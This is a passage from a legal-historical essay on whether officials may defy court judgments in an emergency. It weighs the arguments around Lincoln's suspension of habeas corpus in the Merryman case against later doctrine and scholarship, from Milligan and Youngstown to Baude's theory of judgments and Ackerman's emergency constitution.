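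Members of the Lincoln administration did not always agree about what was necessary. According to *Lincoln, the Constitution of Necessity, and the Necessity of Constitutions* (2006), the administration invoked the doctrine when many in the cabinet thought that no necessity existed. In May 1863, after General Ambrose Burnside had arrested the antiwar politician Clement Vallandigham, Lincoln told Burnside that some of the cabinet perhaps doubted the need for the arrest, but that since he had done it, they would all see him through.

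Bates's defense of refusing the writ is also in tension with his concession that a decision by any of the departments is irrevocable and binds the parties to the case. The government is a party when a prisoner sues his jailer, so Bates could justify the refusal only by denying that the court had jurisdiction. That argument gives an official no ground for disobeying an order that a court had the power to make.

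### Locke's prerogative

The argument from necessity has an older source in John Locke, the English philosopher whose *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) the American founders knew well. Locke used the word prerogative for a ruler's power to act at his own discretion for the public good where the law is silent, and sometimes against the law. He argued that rulers need this power because legislatures are not always in session and are too large to act quickly, and because nobody can foresee every accident when writing laws. Applying a law strictly can also do harm, he wrote, as when it would forbid pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading.

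Lincoln's argument closely resembles Locke's, down to the absent legislature, but the resemblance is much weaker when the obstacle is a judge. Locke listed legislative, executive and foreign-affairs powers and gave the courts no separate branch, so he never considered a ruler who sets aside a judgment. He also thought that people form governments largely because nobody should be the judge in his own case, which is the complaint about Bates. Locke held that no judge on earth can settle whether a ruler has used prerogative well, so the people must decide, and in the last resort they may rebel.

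It is doubtful that any of this passed into American law. Mortenson (2019) argues in *Article II Vests the Executive Power, Not the Royal Prerogative* that making the president the chief executive did not give him the powers of a king. Bates unintentionally gave this view some support when he wrote that the framers took several powers of the English crown, such as the veto and the pardon, and granted them to the president one by one. If the framers listed the prerogatives they meant to keep, it is hard to see why they would have left out the largest.

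A defender can do without Locke's authority, however, and say that every government has such a power because no government can last without it.

### Paulsen's two theories

Paulsen has made two separate arguments. In his 1993 article, he argued that the usual compromise between presidents and courts is incoherent, but he declined to say whether Lincoln was right.

Most lawyers accept that a president may pardon or veto on constitutional grounds that the courts have rejected. Thomas Jefferson pardoned everyone convicted under the Sedition Act of 1798, although judges had upheld it. Andrew Jackson vetoed the recharter of the Bank of the United States because he thought it unconstitutional, although the Supreme Court had held the opposite. Both made the departmentalist argument that the branches are equal, as Bates later would. Most lawyers also accept that a president must carry out court judgments.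 Paulsen argues that these two views are inconsistent, because executing a judgment is an exercise of presidential power, as a pardon is. A president who may follow his own reading of the Constitution when pardoning may therefore also follow it when deciding whether to execute a judgment. If the courts have the last word, they could in principle review vetoes and pardons too, and the president would be independent only when they chose not to intervene.

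The natural reply is that the Constitution gives courts "the judicial power", and that deciding a case means little if the loser can overrule the decision. The law professor Thomas Merrill objected to Paulsen that the president would become both prosecutor and court of last resort. Paulsen answered that separate branches need not be equally strong. He noted that Alexander Hamilton had called the judiciary the weakest of the three, dependent on the executive even to enforce its judgments, and argued that a court's reasons would still carry moral and political weight. Paulsen also complained that nobody had done the historical research to show that "the judicial power" included final judgments. Baude later took up that question.

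A more modest compromise, which Paulsen calls "Merryman Lite", would let the president refuse only judgments that a court had no jurisdiction to give. If the court decides whether it had jurisdiction, the president has no independence left. If the president decides, he is already refusing judgments that he considers legally mistaken, and Paulsen sees no reason to treat jurisdictional mistakes differently from other legal mistakes.

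Paulsen's theory extends well beyond emergencies. The consequences he lists include Eisenhower refusing to enforce the school desegregation decisions, Nixon keeping the White House tapes, and a president declining to help enforce abortion rights. A president could even refuse to enforce a judgment between two private citizens. Paulsen considers a compromise in which presidents claim the power but obey "in all but the most extreme, emergency situations". He rejects it because an official who is certain that an order violates the Constitution has sworn not to go along with it. The best-known theory of the Merryman power therefore offers little support for an exception limited to emergencies.

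Some scholars dispute the argument's starting point. Mader argues in *Taking Care with Text* that the "Laws" the president must faithfully execute do not include the Constitution, and that the president has no independent power to interpret it. The wider debate continues, and *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism*, a recent law review article, still cites Paulsen for one side.

Paulsen's later essay, *The Constitution of Necessity* (2004), is much closer to Lincoln's first argument. Paulsen argues that the Constitution contains a principle of national self-preservation, which ordinarily guides how to read particular clauses but overrides them in extraordinary cases. In his view, the president's oath gives the president the main responsibility for judging when such a case has arisen. He draws on an 1864 letter in which Lincoln used the comparison of amputation, where a limb may be removed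 to save a life but a life is never sensibly given up to save a limb.

Benjamin Curtis, a former justice who had dissented in *Dred Scott*, raised the main objection to this kind of reasoning in 1862. If a president may ignore one constitutional prohibition because he thinks doing so will help defeat the enemy, Curtis wrote, he may ignore all of them for the same reason. Lincoln's best reply came in 1863, in a public letter to Erastus Corning and other New York Democrats. He wrote that he could no more believe wartime arrests would cost Americans their liberties in peacetime than that a man would acquire a taste for emetics during an illness and live on them after he recovered. Lincoln's conduct partly supports this, since he held the 1864 election on schedule although he had expected to lose it. But a patient usually knows when he has recovered, whereas under Bates's rule the official who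 benefits from the emergency also decides when it is over.

### What judges cannot know

Law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges lose most of their usual advantages in an emergency, because the facts are new and often secret, the executive has most of them, and delay is harmful. They conclude that judges who second-guess the executive will make things worse more often than better. They accept that the executive will make mistakes too, but see no reason to think that its mistakes are especially bad in emergencies. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they answer the worry about tyranny by arguing that elections and public opinion restrain modern presidents more than legal rules do.

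The idea is at least as old as the Civil War controversy over habeas corpus. *War Power of the President*, a pamphlet supporting the executive, argues that if courts could assess military necessity, the Constitution would not need a suspension power.

This is a strong argument for judges to hold back, but a weaker one for officials to disobey a judge who doesn't, and Posner and Vermeule address it mainly to judges. A court that knows it lacks information can ask for it in private, shorten the hearing, or pause its order while a higher court reviews it. In the foreign-aid case of February 2025, the chief justice acted within hours. The defender's best reply is that some emergencies move faster than that, and that a judge who hears evidence in private still relies on what the executive chooses to show him. Both points are true, but the second also means that nobody outside the executive can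 tell a real emergency from a false one, which is a poor reason to trust the official who claims it. The pamphlet's point also weakens the case for disobedience, because the Constitution already contains a conditional exception for courts that cannot cope with a rebellion, so there is less need to find an unwritten one.

### Eisgruber's narrower defence

The constitutional scholar Christopher Eisgruber answered Paulsen in *The Most Competent Branches* (1994). He thought that a branch's authority to interpret the Constitution should depend on how well equipped it is to settle the question at hand, so presidents should normally respect court judgments. Lincoln may still have been right in 1861 because the circumstances were so extreme, but that would not give presidents a general power to set judgments aside.

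This account avoids most of the trouble about desegregation and the Nixon tapes. It is also less useful to an official facing a court order, because it describes one case and gives her no rule. Eisgruber's defenders can say that it is not meant to give one. Criminal courts sometimes acquit people who broke the law to prevent something worse, and nobody treats those acquittals as general permission to break the law. Jefferson and the law professor Oren Gross hold a related view, that an official who breaks the law out of necessity should do so openly and let the public judge.

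Locke warned that the reigns of good princes had been the most dangerous to the people's liberties, because worse successors cited them as precedent for claiming the same powers. Merryman has been used in roughly this way, although, as Tillman showed, the case involved no release order, and the general relied on a suspension of habeas corpus, not on necessity. A defender of the precedent can still cite Bates's formal opinion, which did claim a right to refuse the writ. The opinion shows what the administration believed, but no court approved it, and Paulsen reported in 1993 that he knew of no judge or scholar who defended Lincoln's defiance on Bates's reasoning.

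### The conditions that defenders attach

Lincoln, Bates and their successors all put limits on what they defended, except in the 1993 version of Paulsen's theory. No single writer accepts every limit below, but together the limits form a test for judging a particular refusal to obey a court.

- **The danger is to the government's survival.** Bates wrote of an insurrection that threatened "the very existence of the nation", and said that the power was no part of a president's ordinary duty in peacetime. A policy setback or an expensive injunction would not qualify.
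- **The ordinary courts and marshals cannot contain it.** Bates took this from the Act of 1795. It has to be true of the danger itself, and a judge's unwelcome ruling does not prove it.
- **Obeying this particular order would bring the harm about.** Lincoln's question makes sense only if keeping the one law would cost all the others. The order to produce Merryman probably fails here.
- **The legislature cannot act in time.** Lincoln and Locke both relied on this. In Lincoln's case it stopped being true on 4 July 1861.
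- **The breach is as small as possible.** Lincoln spoke of violating one law to a very limited extent, and his orders to Scott applied only near a military line. Bates required probable cause against each prisoner.
- **It is temporary.** Bates called the power "temporary and exceptional". The Philadelphia lawyer Horace Binney, in a pamphlet of December 1861, likewise described a right to hold someone in "temporary denial or delay" of bail, trial or discharge, as Binney put it.
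- **The official answers for it afterwards.** For Bates this meant impeachment, for Locke the judgment of the people, and for Lincoln a report to Congress, which could legislate as it saw fit. None of them required anyone outside the executive to agree beforehand.

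## The argument that a court's judgment binds even in an emergency

People who think a president must obey a court's judgment even in an emergency object that Lincoln's defenders let him act without convincing anyone outside the executive. They accept that governments sometimes need unusual powers in emergencies. They argue that the Constitution already provides for this, mainly through Congress, and that an official who thinks a judge is about to cause a disaster should go to a higher court.

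### Taney's reasons

The opinion that Chief Justice Taney sent to Lincoln is mostly about who may suspend habeas corpus. According to the Circuit Court, D. Maryland report, Taney had thought the answer too plain to dispute. When Aaron Burr's conspiracy alarmed President Jefferson in 1807, Jefferson gave his evidence to Congress and let it decide whether to suspend the writ. Nobody in the debate suggested that he could have done so himself.

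Taney then pointed out that the Suspension Clause is in the article on Congress, while the article on the president lists his powers in plain words and never mentions suspension. The framers had also given the president a short term, required the Senate's consent to his treaties, and barred Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. Taney could not believe that people so wary of executive power had silently given the president a power that the English had taken from their kings. In England only Parliament could suspend the writ, so on Lincoln's theory an American president had more power over a citizen's liberty than Queen Victoria had. Taney also quoted Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote in 1807 that if public safety required a suspension, "it is for the legislature to say so."

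The argument from the clause's position is probably the weakest of these. Baude points out that the president's veto is also in the article on Congress, and that the clause limits a power without granting it to anyone. Marshall's remark was an aside, since nobody had suspended the writ in the case before him. The English history is harder to answer, because England faced rebellions and invasions for nearly two centuries while leaving suspension to Parliament. The best reply is Lincoln's point about the danger of waiting for Congress, which was usually harder to assemble than Parliament.

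Taney said less about why a president must obey a judge. He read the president's duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed as a duty to carry them out as the courts interpret them. If someone resists a court by force, the president must help the court, and in doing so acts "in subordination to judicial authority." Taney saw no ground for a different rule "in any emergency, or in any state of things", and he denied that a government of limited powers could gain new powers from the need to defend itself.

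Part of Taney's argument is broader than it needs to be. If the president must always follow the courts' interpretation of the law, then opinions bind him as well as judgments, and Lincoln had rejected that view in his inaugural address. But one can agree with Lincoln about opinions and still think that his general had to answer the writ. Taney also left more room for emergencies than his language suggests. He accepted that Congress may suspend habeas corpus in a rebellion, and he said that its judgment about public safety is conclusive, so no court could overrule it.

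### Milligan and the theory of necessity

In 1866 government lawyers made the argument from necessity before the Supreme Court in the case of Lambdin Milligan, a civilian. Soldiers had arrested him at his home in Indiana two years earlier, and a military commission had sentenced him to hang for conspiring against the government.

The government's lawyers argued that the president had judged a military trial necessary and that the Court was in no position to disagree. They said the conspirators' secret society claimed 100,000 members in Indiana, Ohio and Illinois, so no jury could be found and a mob would have destroyed any courthouse that held the trial. They added that anyone the Army wronged could sue once peace came. They also relied on Andrew Jackson, who, as the general defending New Orleans in 1815, had arrested a federal judge for issuing a writ of habeas corpus. The judge later fined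 him $1,000, and Congress eventually refunded the money with interest. The lawyers took the refund as proof that necessity had justified Jackson, but it supports the other side at least as well, since Jackson had paid the fine and the relief came from Congress.

Justice David Davis answered them in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex parte Milligan*. He called the Constitution "a law for rulers and people, equally in war and in peace" and denied that any emergency could suspend it. He thought the theory of necessity was false because the Constitution already gives the government every power it needs to survive. This answers Lincoln, who had asked whether he must lose all the laws to keep one, because in Davis's view no president ever faces that choice.

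Davis cited the Union's victory as evidence, but it is weak evidence because the Union won while Lincoln was suspending habeas corpus on his own authority and the Army was trying civilians. Davis was more persuasive about the future. He wrote that the nation could not expect always to have wise rulers and that "wicked men, ambitious of power" might one day hold the office of Washington and Lincoln, so a power that seems safe with Lincoln must also be safe with such men.

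*Milligan* is less absolute than its best-known sentences suggest. Davis agreed that in a great crisis there must be a power "somewhere" to suspend habeas corpus, and that the government need not then produce its prisoners. He also made an exception for places where war has overthrown the courts. But Indiana's federal court had met throughout the war and had regularly tried people for similar offenses, so the Court could check the claim of necessity against the record and reject it. All nine justices agreed that the commission had no power to try Milligan, though four of them thought Congress could have authorized such trials.

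Yoo (2009) argues in *Lincoln and Habeas* that the decision has had little effect in wartime. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in 1942, when it allowed a military trial of German saboteurs, and it did not help Japanese Americans in 1944. Yoo is largely right, but the judges ruled for the president in both cases. The cases are therefore evidence that courts are timid in wartime, not that a president may reject a judgment against him.

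The justices in *Milligan* also considered a suggestion that the case was over because the Army had presumably hanged Milligan on schedule. Davis rejected it because he thought no president would execute a man while federal judges were still deciding whether the military had the power to try him.

### Jackson on the incentive to find emergencies

In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, added an argument about incentives. He acknowledged that anyone who has advised a president in an anxious time will see both the practical advantages and the dangers of broad, undefined powers. But the founders knew about emergencies, he wrote, and apart from the suspension of habeas corpus they made no express provision for extraordinary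 powers in a crisis. He suspected they feared that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies."

If declaring an emergency frees an official from a legal limit, the official has a reason to declare one and little reason to end it. Jackson's main example was Germany's Weimar Republic, whose president could suspend basic rights when public order was in danger. German governments used the power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend those rights and never restored them. Britain had also used sweeping emergency powers, but Parliament kept control of them. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *emergency powers are consistent with free government* (2019) quotes Jackson's conclusion that a free country can have emergency powers only if someone outside the executive controls their use.

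Jackson conceded that the foreign evidence might be inconclusive, and Weimar Germany had many other problems. Still, the incentive to claim an emergency is probably stronger for court orders than for emergency powers in general, because an official who has just lost in court knows exactly which legal limit he wants to escape and by when.

### Cooper v. Aaron

The Supreme Court faced something close to Jackson's worry in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958). The school board of Little Rock, Arkansas, was desegregating its schools under a plan that the federal courts had approved. In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School, and President Eisenhower sent the Army to get them in. In February 1958, after months of disorder, the board asked to delay the plan for two and a half years, and a district judge agreed that June.

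The justices held a special session, heard argument on 11 September 1958 and ruled against the delay the next day. In their full opinion they accepted that the board had acted in good faith and that the disorder was real. But they refused to sacrifice the students' rights to it, because the governor and the legislature had largely caused it. A government cannot create an emergency and then cite it as a reason to escape a court's order. The board itself had acted as the argument for obeying judgments requires, by asking a court for more time.

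The Court then declared that its reading of the Constitution in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 desegregation decision, was the supreme law of the land and bound every state official, including those who had not been parties to a case. Departmentalists dislike this passage, and Edwin Meese, Ronald Reagan's attorney general, attacked it in a 1986 speech for confusing the Constitution with the Court's opinions about it. Their objection does not challenge the order to the Little Rock school board, which was a party to the case.

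### Baude's theory of judgments

It is harder to show why a president who may ignore the Court's opinions must carry out its judgments. Edward Hartnett's article *A Matter of Judgment, Not a Matter of Opinion* (1999) is a standard account of the difference, but Hartnett described himself as agnostic about whether a president could lawfully disobey a judgment. Gary Lawson and Christopher Moore defended the president's power to interpret the Constitution in a 1996 article, and Baude counts them among the scholars who would let presidents reject at least some judgments for being wrong. The distinction between judgments and opinions therefore does not prove that a president must obey judgments.

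Baude tries to supply the proof from the founding period. He argues that people at the time understood "the judicial power", which the Constitution gives to federal courts, as a power to settle cases for good. In 1792 Congress asked federal judges to assess the pension claims of wounded veterans, subject to review by the Secretary of War. Five Supreme Court justices, sitting in lower courts, objected that no executive officer could revise a court's decision. Even opponents of the Constitution understood the judicial power this way. The pseudonymous critic Brutus complained that no power above the judges could correct their errors.

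Early presidents acted on the same understanding when they lost. In 1802 Jefferson's attorney general, Levi Lincoln, thought the Supreme Court had misread a treaty when it ordered the return of a French ship, but he advised that the decision was "binding in this particular instance" and no further. In 1809 the governor of Pennsylvania asked President Madison to stop a federal judgment that his state had resisted for years. Madison replied that he had no authority to stop it and that a statute required him to enforce it. When a judge undermined Jefferson's trade embargo in 1808, the administration answered that the court had no jurisdiction to issue such an order. Baude observes that this would have been a strange argument for Jefferson to make if he could ignore any judgment he thought wrong.

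The exception for jurisdiction comes from the ordinary law of private disputes. In 1809 John Marshall refused to undo an old treason judgment from New Jersey, although he thought it was probably mistaken. "The judgment it gave was erroneous, but it is a judgment," he wrote. But if a court had no jurisdiction, lawyers treated the proceeding as if it had not taken place before a judge. James Wilson, one of the first justices, applied both rules to sheriffs. A sheriff's duty on receiving a court's order was "to execute it, not to dispute its validity", though he could judge "at his peril" whether the court had jurisdiction.

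This gives Baude an answer to Paulsen, who sees no principled difference between a mistake about jurisdiction and any other legal mistake. The Constitution lists the kinds of cases that federal courts may decide, but not the right answers. A court has no power to decide a case outside the list, while a court that decides a listed case badly has misused a power it has. Baude compares the second court to a Congress that passes a foolish but constitutional law. The distinction is sound in principle but can be very hard to apply, and Baude himself complains that modern courts have made a mess of it.

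The resulting duty is strict but narrow. In 2015, while the Supreme Court was considering whether certain health-insurance subsidies were lawful, Baude suggested that if the administration lost, it could obey the judgment for the four plaintiffs and keep paying subsidies for everyone else. National Review (2015) called this a "Get Out of Jail Free" card. The administration won, so it had no need to try Baude's suggestion.

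Baude is surprisingly sympathetic to Lincoln on Merryman. He repeats the common mistake that Taney ordered the prisoner's release, but his argument does not depend on it. He thinks the evidence favors treating a valid suspension of habeas corpus as removing the court's jurisdiction, in which case Taney's writ bound nobody. He notes that Bates's arguments for refusing the writ were all ultimately about jurisdiction. The main difficulty he sees is that Lincoln never clearly suspended the writ. Lincoln wrote a letter allowing officers to suspend it, and General Cadwalader told Taney that he had this authority without quite saying that he had used it. *Milligan* is another difficulty, because its account of the writ makes suspension look more like a defense the jailer must prove than a reason not to appear in court.

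### The collateral bar rule

Under the collateral bar rule, American courts generally do not let a person on trial for criminal contempt defend himself by arguing that the injunction he disobeyed was wrong. He had to raise that argument by asking the court to lift the order or by appealing.

The Supreme Court applied the rule in *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947). The federal government had seized the country's soft-coal mines to end a strike and was running them. In November 1946 the union's president, John L. Lewis, announced that his agreement with the government was over. A federal judge issued a temporary order, without hearing from the union, that required him to withdraw the announcement, but the miners walked out. The union argued that a 1932 statute took away the courts' jurisdiction to issue injunctions in labor disputes, but the judge fined the union $3.5 million and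 Lewis $10,000.

The Supreme Court held that the statute did not apply when the government was the employer. A majority added that the union would have had to obey the order even if it had been right about the statute, because a court can preserve the situation while it decides whether it has jurisdiction. The justices reduced the union's fine to $700,000 on condition that it complied. The majority's rule makes Baude's exception much smaller, and he regards the modern doctrine as a departure from the founders' law. The rule is also awkward for any administration that wants to disobey an injunction in an emergency, since the government won the coal case by insisting on it during an emergency.

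*Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) shows how harsh the rule can be. In April 1963 officials in Birmingham, Alabama, obtained an injunction, again without a hearing for the other side, that banned civil rights marches without a permit. Bull Connor, the city's commissioner of public safety, had already made clear he would not give the marchers one. Martin Luther King Jr., Wyatt Tee Walker and other ministers went ahead with marches on Good Friday and Easter Sunday, and the judge sentenced them to five days in jail. The Supreme Court upheld the sentences by five votes to four without deciding whether the injunction was constitutional. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that respect for judicial process was "a small price to pay for the civilizing hand of law."

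Two years later the Court overturned Fred Shuttlesworth's conviction for marching without a permit on the same Good Friday, because the city's permit law gave officials far too much discretion. The marchers had therefore been free to disobey the permit law, but not an injunction that repeated it.

Stewart allowed that the result might have been different if the injunction had been "transparently invalid", or if the ministers had challenged it in court and met with delay. Courts rarely find an order transparently invalid, but a federal appeals court did so in 1986, after the *Providence Journal* defied an order not to publish material from FBI wiretaps. The full court later added that a publisher facing such an order must first make a good-faith attempt to get emergency relief from an appeals court, and may publish only if it cannot get a decision in time.

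That condition is the closest this body of law comes to a necessity exception. It protects free speech, and nothing suggests that the court meant it for officials. It would not help an official who had time to appeal but did not try.

### Asking for a stay

The usual answer to an official who cannot wait for an appeal is that he can ask for a stay. The court considers how likely he is to win the appeal, whether waiting would do irreparable harm, how a stay would affect the other side, and the public interest. An emergency is relevant to at least two of these. The law therefore already lets an official argue necessity to a judge who does not benefit from finding it.

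The government has often done well by asking a higher court to pause an order instead of disobeying it. At the end of April 1952, a district judge ordered it to give up the steel mills, but the Court of Appeals put that order on hold. The Supreme Court heard argument on 12 and 13 May and ruled on 2 June (*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, 1952). For those five weeks, President Truman kept the control of the mills that he said the war effort required, without disobeying any court. Baude and colleagues describe the Trump administration as having a "remarkable winning streak" in its requests to the Supreme Court for interim relief in 2025. They add that the administration chooses which cases to bring, so the streak is weak evidence of how often it is right.

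Trial judges can also adjust their own orders. Baude and colleagues cite Parrillo's finding that an injunction against a federal agency often starts a long negotiation, in which the agency repeatedly asks for more time and the judge often grants it. A judge who fears a clash with officials can declare what the law is without ordering anyone to act, or can leave an order vague enough for officials to comply in their own way.

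These procedures take hours at best. An official with ten minutes cannot use them, although few injunctions give an official only ten minutes.

### The international rule

International human rights law reaches a similar result. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows governments to suspend some rights in a public emergency, and it does not list a detainee's right to go before a court among those they must always respect. In General Comment 29 (2001), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, concluded that governments cannot suspend this right either, because it protects the rights that they must always respect. The bans on torture and arbitrary killing, for example, do little to protect a prisoner unless a judge can demand to see him.

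The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had reasoned in much the same way in its advisory opinion OC-8/87 (1987). The American Convention on Human Rights protects certain rights, and the judicial guarantees essential to them, even in emergencies. The court held that habeas corpus is one of those guarantees, because it lets a judge check that a prisoner is alive, find out where he is, and protect him from torture. The judges had in mind Latin America's recent military governments, under which thousands of detainees had disappeared.

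This is stricter than American law, because the US Constitution expressly allows the suspension of habeas corpus. The United States has ratified the Covenant but not the American Convention, and American courts do not enforce the Covenant directly. The reasoning still helps in judging Merryman, where the main effect of Cadwalader's refusal was to keep a judge from seeing the prisoner.

### Hasty judges and mistaken ones

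Courts can act hastily, as Taney did when he ruled on a major constitutional question within two days of issuing the writ. The government had submitted only a letter from General Cadwalader asking for more time. Chief Justice William Rehnquist later criticized the lack of process. But the haste affected Taney's ruling on suspension, and Cadwalader had refused to produce the prisoner before that ruling.

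The modern rules deal with hasty orders fairly well. A temporary order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days, and the other side can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice or less. The government had much weaker protection in 1861, since Tillman has shown that it probably could not have appealed. The argument that an official should simply seek a stay is therefore much stronger now than it was for Cadwalader.

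Baude accepts that courts can be wrong, but says that a judgment binds even if it rests on "erroneous law or fictional fact." Someone has to make the final decision, and the loser nearly always thinks it was wrong. A bad judgment does limited harm because it settles only one dispute. The president can still contest the rule in the next case, ask Congress to change the law, or pardon someone whom a court has wrongly convicted. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *The President's Duty To Obey Court Judgments* points out that he can also criticize the decision as strongly as he likes. Richard Nixon handed over his tapes in 1974 when the Supreme Court ordered him to, and resigned soon afterwards.

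That leaves Paulsen's question of what Lincoln should have done if Taney had ordered him to stop fighting the war. Under Baude's theory, a court probably has no jurisdiction to run a war, so the order would be void. This is a good answer for that case but risky as a general method. If lawyers decide that every order with terrible consequences must have been outside the court's jurisdiction, they will in effect have restored the necessity exception.

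Hard cases remain, such as when a judge with clear jurisdiction issues a disastrous order that is not obviously void and sets a deadline too short for any appeal. On this view, an official who disobeys has broken the law, whatever good he did, but he has not necessarily acted wrongly. Baude addresses only whether presidents may lawfully disobey a judgment, and expressly sets aside whether they ever ought to. An official who felt he had to disobey could do so and pay the fine, as General Jackson did.

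### Who decides whether a limit applies

Even those who defend the duty accept that it has limits. It does not apply when the court lacks jurisdiction, when the order does not bind the person in question, or, for private litigants at least, when the order is transparently invalid. Congress can also suspend habeas corpus. An official may wrongly claim that one of these limits applies, by mistake or in bad faith, so it matters a great deal who decides whether it does.

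On Baude's account, a president may act on his own view that a court lacked jurisdiction, but a later court can hold his officers to account if he was wrong. Those officers take the same risk as Wilson's sheriff. The collateral bar rule gives courts more control, because they can punish disobedience even while they were still deciding whether they had jurisdiction. Under either approach a judge makes the final decision, whereas Bates claimed that the president is the sole judge.

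Baude's version depends on the later case actually reaching a decision, and Merryman's suit against Cadwalader never did.

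## Exceptions decided by someone other than the official

Congress first authorized the president to suspend habeas corpus in the Act of March 1863, which also helped to shield General Cadwalader from Merryman's suit. The Act therefore contained both of the usual compromises between letting a president judge his own emergencies and requiring officials to obey courts without exception. In one, a legislature lifts the duty in advance, so an officer who keeps his prisoner is not disobeying anyone. In the other, an official breaks the law openly, and other people decide afterwards whether to punish or forgive him.

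### The bargain of March 1863

In *An Act relating to Habeas Corpus, and regulating Judicial Proceedings*, the U.S. Congress let Lincoln suspend the privilege anywhere in the country during the rebellion, whenever "in his judgment" public safety required it. An officer who received a writ no longer had to bring the prisoner to court if he swore that he was holding him under the president's authority. The judge then had to halt the case until the suspension or the rebellion ended. Under this law, Cadwalader's letter to Taney would have been a nearly complete answer if he had sworn to it.

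In return, Congress required the secretaries of state and war to give federal judges the names of the political prisoners they were holding from states where the federal courts still worked normally, with the date of each arrest. If a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges, finished its session without indicting a listed prisoner, the judge had to order his release once he swore allegiance to the government. The judge could also make him post a bond for good behavior. An indicted prisoner could get bail if the offense normally allowed it. So in a loyal state the president could hold a civilian without charge only until the next grand jury ended its session.

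In the middle of the Civil War, Congress allowed an emergency exception to habeas corpus but made it a crime to disobey a judge who ended it. An officer who delayed or refused to carry out a judge's release order faced a fine of at least $500 and at least six months in jail. However, another section of the law made any order of the president a defense to a prosecution over an imprisonment, and an officer whom the president had told to ignore a judge could have tried to use that defense.

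The system depended on the lists, which apparently never came (Dueholm, 2008, *Lincoln's Suspension of the Writ of Habeas Corpus*). The Act called for them "as soon as may be practicable", and when the Senate asked about them, the War Department replied that it had used all possible vigilance but that its rolls were necessarily incomplete. Full lists would have freed the people Lincoln particularly wanted to hold, those who had hurt the war effort without committing a crime. Dueholm concludes that Lincoln successfully evaded the law.

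Congress had foreseen that the secretaries might not cooperate. If they failed to list a prisoner within twenty days, any citizen could petition for the prisoner's release once a grand jury had ended its session without indicting him. Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana civilian whom a military commission had sentenced to hang, petitioned under the Act in 1865 because, as the U.S. Supreme Court recorded, no grand jury had charged him. The safeguard worked because it did not depend on the executive's cooperation, although the war was over by the time he won in 1866.

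### When the legislature is away or would rather not decide

A legislature cannot give permission when it is not sitting. Congress adjourned on 28 March 1861, about two weeks before the war began, and on 15 April Lincoln called it back for 4 July. He could have picked an earlier date, but Maryland did not elect its representatives until June, and members from the North would have had to get past Baltimore. In late April, at least, it is hard to see how he could have obtained a vote in time.

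Congress's response once it met is more awkward for anyone who relies on legislatures. Senator Henry Wilson of Massachusetts proposed a bill expressly ratifying Lincoln's suspension orders. Lincoln's friend Lyman Trumbull of Illinois objected that ratifying the old orders might suggest that Lincoln lacked the power to issue new ones, and he proposed authorizing suspension instead. Neither bill passed. On 6 August Congress added a ratifying clause to an act raising privates' pay to thirteen dollars a month. The clause approved all of the president's acts, proclamations and orders since 4 March "respecting the army and navy" or relating to the militia and volunteers, as if Congress had authorized them beforehand.

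Lawyers still disagree about whether this clause covered the suspension of habeas corpus. One argument that it did is that Lincoln addressed his order of 27 April to the commanding general of the Army, so the order arguably concerned the army. Vladeck, who calls the statute sweeping, notes a debate about whether it covered the suspension and whether it even could have.

The case against seems stronger. The clause never mentions habeas corpus, and Congress did not pass the bill that would have ratified the suspension by name. Ragsdale writes that Congress took "no direct action" on habeas corpus that summer. Nathan Hall, a federal judge in Buffalo, read the record the same way in September 1862. According to Faith's *The Perils of Executive Power*, Hall ruled that the president could not suspend the privilege without Congress and observed that Congress had not yet authorized a suspension.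 Hyman's *Habeas Corpus Act of 1863* and Bautz's *Lincoln's Long Shadow* both date Congress's approval to 1863. In any case, the clause came too late to affect Merryman's detention, since he had already gone home on bail.

Some of the delay was deliberate, because Republicans worried that a statute would imply Lincoln had needed one. Earlier drafts of the 1863 Act said the president "shall be" empowered to suspend the writ. The final text says he "is authorized" to, which members could support whether or not they thought the president had always had the power.

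The Senate's final vote was also a poor example of independent scrutiny. Randall (1922), in *Indemnity Act of 1863*, describes a filibuster that lasted through the night. At about five in the morning the presiding officer unexpectedly called a voice vote, announced that the bill had passed, and refused to let its opponents reopen the question. A legislature controlled by the president's party may be a weak check on him, especially in wartime.

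### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, tried to design a system that avoided this weakness after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) he predicted a cycle in which each attack would bring repressive laws that outlasted the panic, and he did not trust judges to stop it. He proposed that emergency powers expire quickly unless the legislature renewed them by larger and larger majorities. The president could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature could meet and vote. A simple majority could then extend the powers for about two months. The next extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent.

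Current American law does the opposite. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which Ackerman calls a first step that needs radical revision, the president can renew an emergency every year by giving notice, and Congress can end it against his wishes only by overriding his veto. Ackerman's version would also be easier for a court to enforce than an exception that depends on the danger itself, because a judge can check whether a vote took place and what the count was, even when she cannot find out whether the capital is about to fall.

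The Civil War is a hard test for the proposal. The House approved the 1863 Act by 99 votes to 44 (69 percent). The emergency was almost two years old by then, so on Ackerman's schedule Lincoln would have needed 80 percent and would have lost the power to suspend habeas corpus. He might have won over some Democrats by offering narrower terms, which the rule is partly meant to encourage, or the opposition might have used its veto to damage the war effort. Ackerman can answer that he had terrorist attacks in mind, which he thought would frighten the country without threatening its existence. That is fair, but it leaves out the emergency Lincoln and Bates were arguing about.

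Ackerman's scheme would also be hard to enforce. He accepts that it has no chance as a constitutional amendment and suggests passing much of it as a statute. A later Congress could repeal that statute by a simple majority, and would be most likely to do so in the week after an attack.

### Boumediene and the adequate substitute

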